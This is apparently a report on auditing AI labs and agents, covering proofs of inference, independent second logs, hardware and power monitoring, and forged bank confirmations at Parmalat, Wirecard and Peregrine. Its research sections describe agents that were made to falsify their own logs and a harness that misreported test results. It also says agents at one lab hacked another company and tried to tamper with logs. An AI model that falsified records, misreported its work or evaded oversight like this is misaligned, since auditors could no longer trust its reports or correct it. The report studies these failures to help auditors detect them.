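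An alternative is to run the test on machines that belong to someone else, though this is harder when the audited company is a large cloud provider, as Google is. The auditor could also run the test with several independent hosts and compare the results. A forger would then have to deceive or recruit every host, but each additional host is another place from which the model's weights could leak. Schnabl and colleagues note the same trade-off in using several makes of enclave.

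Attestation remains useful against people who can't physically access the hardware, such as an intruder on the network, an employee without access to the data centre, or a company that rents its machines.

### Proofs of inference

To make a proof of inference, a company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. It can then prove mathematically that the committed model produces a particular answer from a particular prompt. The proof doesn't depend on a chip's secrets, and the auditor can check it without rerunning the model.

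Running a language model consists mostly of adding up huge numbers of products. Many proof systems use a method called sumcheck, which lets the auditor check a long sum without adding it up. For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 gives the four results 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the company claims a total of 11.

1. The company adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends what remains, 7x + 2. The auditor puts in 0 and 1 for x and gets 2 and 9, which add up to 11.
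2. The auditor picks a random value for x, say 5, which gives 37. The company sends the original formula with x fixed at 5, which is 15y + 11. With 0 and 1 for y, this gives 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
3. The auditor picks a random value for y, say 4, which gives 71. The auditor then works out f(5, 4) from the original formula and also gets 71.

If the company falsely claims a total of 12, it has to send a false formula in step 1, such as 8x + 2, which gives 42 instead of 37 when x is 5. It must then send another false formula to match, and the auditor finds the mismatch at the end. The lie goes undetected only if the auditor picks a number for which the true and false formulas agree, and real systems choose from so many numbers that this practically never happens. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In a real system, the auditor doesn't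 see the values being added and uses the company's commitments for the final check.

Proofs of inference have become much faster to generate. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite the zkLLM system, which needed nearly 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster, even on larger models. Anthropic and academic collaborators built one, FlashProve, and Solberg (2026) presents the other in *Sable*. Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with future limits on the pace of AI development.

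| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion parameters active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

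The overhead ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable has lower overhead. By either measure, a proof adds far more overhead than running the model in an enclave, which adds a few percent on well-configured GPUs. Proving training is even less practical. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

FlashProve and Sable also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next one. According to Solberg, it doesn't check the random sampling that most chatbots use to choose words, and it doesn't detect when the provider has cut a reply short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where it stops. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs would leak closed weights, so Sable suits models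 whose weights are already public.

Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because the results of ordinary GPU arithmetic can vary slightly from run to run. With Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The proof is about the whole-number version, so the company has to serve that version to its customers for the proof to apply to the model they use.

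An auditor can request proofs for a random sample of answers instead of every answer. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 1,000 logged requests of that length would cost about $64. If the company had used a different model for three requests in a thousand, a sample of that size would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the company would almost certainly be unable to prove that answer. This works only if the log contains the answers that customers actually received, which the auditor can't establish from the proofs.

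## What a log leaves out, and records kept by a second party

Hashes, signatures and attestation check only the entries in an AI agent's log. If the agent sent an email that nothing recorded, all of these checks still pass. Zhao proves the stronger result that an auditor who reads only records written by the audited party has no reliable way to confirm a claim such as "a person approves every external email", even when it is true.

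### Claims an auditor can check

Zhao first rewrites the firm's claim, which is too vague to test. An "auditable" claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email is sent. The new claim is narrower than the original because it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient.

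The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one email broke the policy.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records include every email the claim covers, and each one met the policy.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

| Evidence about the March emails | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which allow email to any address and include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
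| 4 March: the server, agent and gateway logs agree | This email met the policy, but the claim also depends on all the others |
| 6 March, to the press: a click in the chat window, but no grant in the server's log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| An email from the hour for which the firm lost the server's log | Undecidable for this email |
| The fourth email, which only the gateway logged | Undecidable for this email, because a person may have sent it from the agent's account |

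The press email is enough to contradict the claim only if the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved it. Otherwise, the server may have issued a grant and lost the entry.

### The proof

In Zhao's model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. They write the agent's log and may sign it. They may leave actions out of the log, but they never invent any. A second writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records. A method for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

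Now compare two possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with approval | a, b | a, b |
| Emails without approval | None | c |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

The agent's log is the same in both worlds, so a method that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a sound method can only return "undecidable". This holds for a log of any length, because for every history in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of the log.

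Signatures and hash chains don't distinguish the two worlds, because the two logs contain the same entries and have the same hashes. Checkpoints held by an outsider don't either if the agent never logged email c. The gateway's log does, because its entry for c shows that the email went out. A complete log from the authorization server would show that nobody approved it.

The proof rules out only certainty. An auditor who needs only reasonable assurance, as financial auditors do, could still give some weight to an agent's log if leaving out an action would be technically difficult.

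The assumption of an honest second writer is hard to satisfy within one firm. Zhao counts the gateway and the authorization server as independent because they are not run by the agent's team, but managers at the firm could give orders to all three teams. The separate records are therefore a good check on a faulty agent or a careless engineer, but a poor one on those managers. The method also requires every email to pass through the gateway, which would have no record of emails the agent sent by another route. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

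### False logs that pass verification

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs that real agent software writes. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account does not prove what the party did.

In one audit, a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and quoted the file and line behind each verdict. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept only an append-only log that they wrote themselves, and the other 13 lacked even that. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

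The researchers then made aider, a coding agent, falsify its own record while keeping a hash chain over it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a statement, which the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In tests with GPT-5.5, the saved records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Most of the missing calls never ran because SWE-agent had rejected them, but an auditor investigating what a model tried to do would still want to know about them. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

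### Why closer reading doesn't help much

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can detect a false record. They had five coding agents attempt 14 programming tasks, then removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 records. They showed readers the altered and original versions in separate sessions.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Original records it called altered |
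|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the originals. Claude was the best at telling the versions apart but missed half of the alterations. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick them out with both versions side by side, so readers would probably catch a larger share of cruder alterations.

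Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply as doubtful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged the faithful records more often than those with omissions. Newer models may detect more contradictions, but Zhao's proof shows that no reader can detect an omission that leaves the rest of the record consistent.

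With the records, the same models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But each overstated the share of its evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points compared with a mechanical check. An auditor who uses a language model to review logs should therefore not rely on its statement that the evidence is corroborated.

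### A second record of the same run

A harness has to call the model and act on the machine where it works. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record at each point. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and another program logged each process that started and each file that changed.

A script then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record was an addition or a change. These are the financial auditor's tests for completeness and occurrence, run on every entry instead of a sample. The script needed a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

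| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged for additions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, records not used to write the comparison rules | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the first exemptions, 1 with the final list |
| Three harnesses with a new model, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the first test's 37 false alarms arose because a harness doesn't send a run's last tool output back to the model, which is harmless. The final list of exemptions leaves only one false alarm, but the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading these records, so that result understates the false alarm rate. The second test is much better evidence because the researchers committed to the rules before the records existed. Its check for omissions did flag 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all because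 SWE-agent had really dropped tool calls.

A check that never raised an alarm would also score zero, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, and the script flagged every one. In an adversarial test, the original check caught 65 of 100 fabrications, and a repaired version caught all 50 in the second round.

Recording the machine's activity as well as the model's messages proved necessary. In one experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failing test had passed and wrote the same false result in its own record, so the two matched. The log of processes still contained the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Checking that log revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness reported one, and raised no alarm in the 14 runs where the harness reported accurately.

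All of this assumes that the operator, who controls the ledger, is honest. The model provider's copies offer some protection against a dishonest one. For the second test, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which also matched.

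The study covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the checks would work on an agent that runs for days. The ledger recorded only whether a command succeeded, not what it printed, so it could not expose a change to the text of a run's last tool output.

### Second writers for an agent

The best party to keep a second record is usually one that already takes part in the action, much as a bank can confirm a balance because it holds the money. A mail company can log the emails it delivers, and a supplier can log the orders it receives. A model provider can log what the model proposed, but often not whether the action followed. Zhao wants standards to require, for each deployment, a named second record-keeper for every class of consequential action and routine comparison of the two records.

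The second record has to include enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that falls short because it shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned.

An operator can also make an action depend on its record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a program that checks each tool call against a policy and saves its decision in a database before replying. If it can't save the decision, it doesn't give permission. Shaw made parts of the system crash, freeze or fill up in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and no decision that reached an agent was missing from the log. For comparison, Shaw also had the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Five crashes then lost seven decisions that agents had already received, and the hash chains still passed verification.

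This safeguard slows the system down. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer could make about 58 decisions a second on the laptop that Shaw used. That is enough for emails, but perhaps not for thousands of agents opening files. By default, the product also lets an agent go ahead without a decision and records the gap, so an auditor should check which setting the operator chose. The log shows what the program permitted, which may differ from what the agent did. In the tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting.

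### Estimating what every log missed

When no single log covers everything, an auditor can compare two logs to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. Suppose one log lists 80 of an agent's actions, another lists 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the agent's actions, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. The two logs together list 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

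Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method by replaying agent sessions while killing and restarting the programs that carried their logs. One of the two lists came from those logs, and the other came from the end state, meaning the files, data and sent messages that existed when the run ended. The method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. If those count as failures, the success rate is about 90%, which doesn't clearly meet the study's 90% target. Without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

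The calculation assumes that the logs don't tend to lose the same actions. If they do, the overlap is misleadingly large and the estimate too low. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the end state. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time and was barely wider, so the problem would not have been visible from the result. An agent hiding its actions would cause this kind of loss. The method therefore suits an honest operator with unreliable logs, and an auditor who suspects deception should not rely on it.

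### Second writers for a training run

For a training run on rented chips, the cloud provider's bills can serve as the second record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's computing work as follows:

computing work = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips

The provider would add up the customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours on the bill. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days pays for 720,000 chip-hours. If the training logs account for only 600,000, the auditor can ask what the chips did for the other 120,000. Bills are good evidence of quantity because the provider doesn't want to undercharge and the customer doesn't want to overpay, but the bills don't show which model the customer trained.

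Electricity readings can help reveal undeclared training. In most large training runs, thousands of chips repeat the same steps together, so the data centre's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for that rhythm in simulated power readings. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as inference (ordinary use of a finished model) but had not otherwise disguised. The most successful disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but with a full day of readings the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

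*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted in April that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates. Kimpson and colleagues have since begun to provide those rates, but only in simulation and only for training disguised as inference.

Meters closer to the chips give a clearer signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a monitor that learned what a GPU's current looks like during permitted work, then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an independent meter can still depend on the audited party's honesty during set-up, because if the operator secretly trained a model while the monitor was learning, the monitor could treat training as normal and miss it later.

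These methods all require the auditor to know where the chips are. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looks for undeclared data centres in the accounts of the national electricity grid, though it excludes sites that generate their own power.

### Privacy and collusion

Delay and storage are weak objections to keeping a second record, at least for a single agent. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond. The ledger needed 1.08 times the storage of the harness's own records, or 2.78 times in the researchers' setup.

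Privacy is a better objection, because a full second record is another copy of every prompt, document and customer message. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the verdict depends on, and limiting who can read them and for how long. For instance, a mail gateway needs to keep the recipient and a hash of the attachment, but not the text of the email. This works for a specific question decided in advance, but less well in an investigation, when the auditor doesn't yet know which details will matter.

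*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all the traffic going in and out of a whole data centre. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the traffic. Later the auditor can pick hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the auditor. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

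The design also allows for mutual distrust, since the operator can watch the line to the auditor to make sure that only hashes leave, and neither side has to trust a chip that the other controls. It is still a proposal, and it would require storing an enormous amount of traffic. It doesn't directly stop secret work inside the data centre, though it makes the results hard to get out.

Collusion is harder to rule out when the second party is a business partner. A cloud provider may not want to expose its largest customer, and a small software vendor may do what its client asks. A false story is harder to arrange when two outside parties with different interests keep records. As another check, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust. This can show that the declared work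 took place, but it can't rule out undeclared work.

### When the lab is both operator and provider

An AI company's internal use of its models is the hardest case. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that outside customers reach a model through metered and logged interfaces with limited permissions. Inside the company, an AI system may be able to change production software or direct other AI systems with little human oversight. If the company also owns the data centre, the agent's log, the gateway's log, the provider's copies and the compute accounts all belong to the party under audit.

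When a company's AI agents touch an outside party's systems, that party may have an independent record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face may have had server logs of the intrusion that OpenAI could not edit. But an agent that stays inside its own company's network leaves no outside record.

The main substitute so far has been to send in outside investigators. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents had tried to tamper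 with logs. Investigators on site can ask for records the company did not think to offer, but most of the records they can examine there are still the company's own.

When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it also asked the company to confirm in writing a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. Anthropic wrote the answers, so they aren't an independent record, and METR could not publish them. But they make deception riskier, because a missing log is easier to explain as an accident than a false answer to a direct question.

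METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations. METR wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of internal AI use.

A lab could give auditors stronger evidence by letting an outside company meter its chips or electricity and comparing the totals with its internal logs. This could reveal a large hidden training run, but probably not a single agent that ran for a few minutes outside the logged path, because its power use would be too small to distinguish from the data centre's normal variation.

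## Third-party confirmations and how they were forged

A bank's record of a company's money, or a cloud provider's record of the company's chip use, is good evidence only if it reaches the auditor without passing through the company. The auditors of Parmalat, Wirecard and Peregrine Financial all had documents that appeared to be bank confirmations of large balances. The money did not exist, and each fraud collapsed soon after somebody insisted on asking the bank directly.

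### The steps of a bank confirmation

A confirmation is a third party's direct reply to an auditor about a fact. The international standard, ISA 505, and the matching Australian standard, published by the country's standards board (AUASB), require auditors to keep control of their confirmation requests. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its standard, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

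Suppose a company says it has €5 million at a bank.

1. The auditor chooses the account and writes the request. The form can state the balance and ask whether the bank agrees, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, since nobody can complete it by just signing, but fewer banks reply.
2. The auditor decides who should answer and checks the address, ideally against a source outside the company's control, such as a regulator's register of banks.
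3. The auditor sends the request. An employee of the company must not post it.
4. The bank replies straight to the auditor. If the reply goes to the company first, the auditor asks the bank to send it again. A reply by telephone alone doesn't count.
5. The auditor looks for signs of tampering, such as an unfamiliar return address, a missing signature, or no copy of the original request.

If no reliable answer arrives, the auditor needs to get evidence another way, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's own secure website. Auditors sometimes ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. This provides much weaker evidence, because no reply could mean either that the bank agrees or that the company intercepted the letter.

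Managers sometimes refuse to let the auditor ask a third party for confirmation. Under ISA 505, the auditor then has to find out why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, and reconsider the risk of fraud. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must tell the people who oversee the managers and consider what it means for the audit opinion.

A board member complained in the PCAOB's *Statement on Consideration of Concept Release on Possible Revisions to the Standard* that the rules then in force required American auditors to confirm only accounts receivable, the money that customers owe. The revised standard also covers cash and lets auditors look directly at the bank's records instead of writing to the bank.

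### Parmalat: a letter from the wrong sender

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group with about 36,000 employees, hid its losses in a Cayman Islands subsidiary called Bonlat. Managers filled Bonlat's books with invented deals, including the sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer. Bonlat then needed a bank account to hold the supposed proceeds. According to testimony described by Storelli in *Corporate Governance Failures*, finance chief Fausto Tonna said the managers picked Bank of America at random and created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer.

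By the end of 2002 the account supposedly held €3.95 billion in cash and securities, according to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A.* The auditor, Grant Thornton, approved Bonlat's financial statements relying on a forged confirmation, which Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* dates to 6 March 2003. Grant Thornton said that Bonlat had shown it the letter, according to ICMR's *PARMALAT How the Milk Spilled*. If so, the auditor lost control of the confirmation at step 4, because the reply came from the company it was auditing. A letter to the bank's published address would have exposed the forgery nine months earlier.

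Grant Thornton may have accepted the letter because two of its partners knew of the fraud, rather than through carelessness. Italian law required Parmalat to change its main auditor every nine years, and Deloitte took over in 1999. *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) reports an allegation that the partners, Lorenzo Penca and Maurizio Bianchi, feared that Deloitte would discover the fraud. They allegedly suggested creating Bonlat to hold the fictitious assets, and Grant Thornton stayed on as Bonlat's auditor. According to The Independent, a judge made similar accusations against the two men. Grant Thornton had maintained that it was a victim. If the allegation was right, a stricter procedure would not have helped, since the people responsible for following it were complicit.

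Deloitte made a different mistake by relying on Grant Thornton's work for an account that held about 38% of the group's assets, when it could have asked for its own confirmation. Storelli cites reports that Deloitte's Italian firm received warnings about Bonlat from Deloitte offices abroad and worried that Parmalat would drop it if it raised the alarm.

In December 2002, a Merrill Lynch analyst asked why Parmalat kept borrowing small sums on complicated terms while its cash holdings grew. The analyst calculated that the company was losing money by holding so much cash and debt at once, and advised investors to sell. An auditor could have taken the same pattern as a reason to check the bank letter more carefully.

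The fraud came to light in late 2003. Deloitte would not vouch for the value of a Cayman Islands fund in which Parmalat claimed to have invested about €500 million, and on 8 December Parmalat said it could not repay a bond. According to the SEC, the chairman's son told a New York investment firm the next day that most of the cash wasn't there. Consob, the Italian market regulator, told Grant Thornton to check the account, and Bank of America answered that the document was false. Storelli describes the answer as a three-line fax sent on 9 December, but the Taipei Times (2003), reporting Parmalat's own announcement, dates it to 17 December. Parmalat was insolvent before the end of the year.

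In December 2008 a Milan court sentenced Parmalat's founder, Calisto Tanzi, to ten years in prison. It fined Grant Thornton's former Italian affiliate, by then renamed Italaudit, €240,000 and confiscated another €455,000, as JURIST's *Parmalat founder sentenced to 10 years for role in fraud scheme* (2008) reported.

### Wirecard: a trustee in place of a bank

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth €24.6 billion when it joined the country's leading share index in September 2018, according to Fortune (2020). The company said that partner firms processed payments for it in Asia and that trustees held the resulting cash. By 2019, these trustee accounts supposedly held more than half of Wirecard's cash, according to Silicon Canals.

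EY approved Wirecard's accounts for over a decade. An unsigned case study, Forensic Legibility's *Corporate Treasury Verification Failure Through Unconfirmed Trustee Account Balances at Wirecard*, says that EY relied for years on bank statements and trustee confirmations that reached it through Wirecard or its intermediaries. If so, EY lost control at two steps. At step 2, it agreed to ask a trustee, who can describe the arrangement, instead of the bank, which knows the balance. At step 4, it accepted documents that Wirecard could have altered.

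Newspapers began reporting irregularities at Wirecard in February 2019, which led the company to hire KPMG for a special audit. In April 2020, KPMG said it could not confirm at least €1 billion in cash or the existence of 34 clients, according to the student-written history on UBC Wiki. Two months later, the banks themselves provided proof that the bank documents were false.

By then Wirecard was claiming that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, sat in two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). In June, the banks told EY they could not match the account numbers to any account (Philstar, 2020). BPI said Wirecard's auditor had shown it a document naming Wirecard as a client, and called the document "spurious" (ABS-CBN, *Wirecard slumps 40 percent as search for missing billions turns to Philippines*). BDO said its document carried forged signatures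 of bank officers (Inquirer, *Wirecard scandal*) and blamed a rogue employee (Fortune). The Philippine central bank announced on 21 June that none of the money had entered the country's financial system (DW, *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*, 2020).

Wirecard then admitted that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist. It pointed to signs that the trustee had tried "to deceive the auditor" (quoted in FF News, *Wirecard says missing €1.9 billion probably does not even exist*). That explanation suited Wirecard, which was presenting itself as a victim. The trustee, a Philippine lawyer named Mark Tolentino, denied any irregularities (Rappler).

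Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in April 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and denied the charges.

### Peregrine: the right procedure, the wrong address

Peregrine Financial, an American futures broker, faked far less money, but its owner, Russell Wasendorf, kept up the deception for longer. He stole customers' money and hid the shortfall with false bank statements. In a signed statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, he wrote that the forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier.

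Peregrine's auditor, who worked alone, did send a confirmation request. The CFTC (2013) found that Peregrine's accounting staff had prepared the form and the envelope and supplied the address, a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature on the form and returned it. The auditor posted the request personally and received a reply, but had lost control of the process at step 2, and the later steps could not restore it. At the end of 2011 the accounts held about $215 million less than Peregrine reported.

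Wasendorf deceived the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, in the same way. The NFA sent its own forms to the post office box, and he mailed them back with invented balances, according to Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*. He had therefore written both of the confirmations of the same balance that Peregrine's auditor and regulator seemed to have obtained independently. In 2009 an anonymous tipster urged the NFA to check Peregrine's bank information (Fox, 2012), but the fraud lasted another three years.

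After another futures broker, MF Global, collapsed in 2011, the NFA began requiring brokers to use Confirmation.com, a service that sends questions to banks electronically. Wasendorf resisted, then agreed, and attempted suicide on 9 July 2012. The CFTC charged him with fraud the next day. He received a 50-year prison sentence, and the CFTC permanently barred the auditor from practising before it.

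Much of the evidence that electronic confirmation ended the fraud comes from the company that sells it. Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) relies on the company's founder, Brian Fox, for its account of Wasendorf's last weeks, and Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* reports the company's own announcement. The timing makes the claim plausible. The electronic system helped because Wasendorf could no longer choose the address for confirmation requests. A telephone call to a number from the bank's own directory, followed by a letter to the address the bank gave, would probably have worked just as well.

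### What electronic confirmation can't catch

On a confirmation platform, the auditor picks the bank from a list of institutions the platform has checked, the company authorises the bank to answer, and a bank employee logs in and enters the balance. This protects steps 2 to 4 against false addresses and intercepted letters.

The auditor then has to check the platform itself. The PCAOB tells auditors to find out whether the platform's controls work and whether the audited company could override them, for example because it owns part of the platform. If the company could, the auditor is not allowed to use the platform.

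A bank employee with a genuine login can enter a false balance even through a secure channel. If BDO was right about a rogue employee, an electronic request might have reached a similar person. Asking a second department of the bank would make this kind of fraud harder. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider what they know about a respondent's motives and independence when choosing whom to ask.

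An invented respondent is a greater danger when the third party isn't a bank, because banks have licences and regulators, and a confirmation platform can check them before it lets them join. A trustee, a reseller or a small supplier may be one person with a letterhead and a rented office, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the business exists and could hold what it claims to hold. For example, a lawyer who says that a bank is holding €1.9 billion should be able to get the bank to confirm it.

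Confirmations are also poor at revealing what the company has left out. An auditor who asks five banks about five accounts learns nothing about a loan from a sixth. The PCAOB suggests asking known banks about loans and guarantees as well as cash, but this doesn't help with lenders the auditor doesn't know about.

Even an accurate confirmation usually covers only one date. Suppose a company borrows money for the last five days of every 90-day quarter so that its balance looks healthy on the reporting date. A confirmation for that date will be accurate but misleading. If the auditor asks about a random day in the quarter instead, there is a 94% chance that the balance won't include the borrowed money.

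### Confirmations in an AI audit

An AI auditor could ask similar questions of a cloud company, a model provider or an outside evaluator. All three hold useful records, but AI auditing has no established procedure for getting them to answer an auditor directly.

| Who would reply | What exists today | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Bills and usage records for rented chips | A signed statement of chip-hours, sent straight to the AI auditor |
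| Model provider | Stored copies of some requests and replies | A direct answer on how many calls an operator made, with hashes of their contents |
| Outside evaluator | Reports that some evaluators, such as METR, publish themselves | A duty to tell the auditor about every evaluation, including unpublished ones |

The cloud confirmation would require the smallest change to current practice. Financial auditors can already ask a supplier how much a company owes it, and the PCAOB lists such debts among the things that confirmations can test for completeness. An AI auditor would need the cloud company to state how much computing it supplied as well as how much money it is owed. The form should leave the total blank so that the cloud company has to look it up. If a lab's training logs account for 600,000 chip-hours and the form already gives that figure, the cloud company might sign without checking.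 The form should also cover subsidiaries and resellers, since a lab that wanted to hide a training run could rent the chips under another name.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in AI companies that rent their chips, so they stand to lose if an audit of one of those companies goes badly. Their answers to an auditor still have some value, because a false signed statement would expose them to legal trouble, but the auditor should compare those answers with other evidence, such as the payments in the lab's bank account. If a lab trains on its own chips, there is no cloud company to ask.

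Dai and colleagues compared 708 model calls with the provider's copies and showed that matching call logs this way is technically possible, but they were checking their own experiment. If an operator downloads the provider's copies and forwards them, the auditor has the same problem Grant Thornton had with the letter from Bonlat. To avoid this, the provider would have to send the copies, or at least their hashes, directly to the auditor, and keep the copies long enough for the audit.

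An evaluator's confirmation should cover how the evaluation was done and reported, as well as whether the report is genuine. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell whether somebody softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. The auditor could therefore ask the evaluator which version of the model it tested, what it was not allowed to examine, and what the company asked it to change. An evaluator that hopes for more work from the company has a reason to give bland answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Both measures would make sense for evaluators too.

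A lab might also commission three evaluations and show the auditor only the best one. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, so the auditor could write to all of them, including those the lab didn't mention, and ask whether they had tested the lab's systems. The auditor could then use the replies to check whether the lab had disclosed all its evaluations. A similar check for undisclosed bank accounts is hard because there are thousands of banks.

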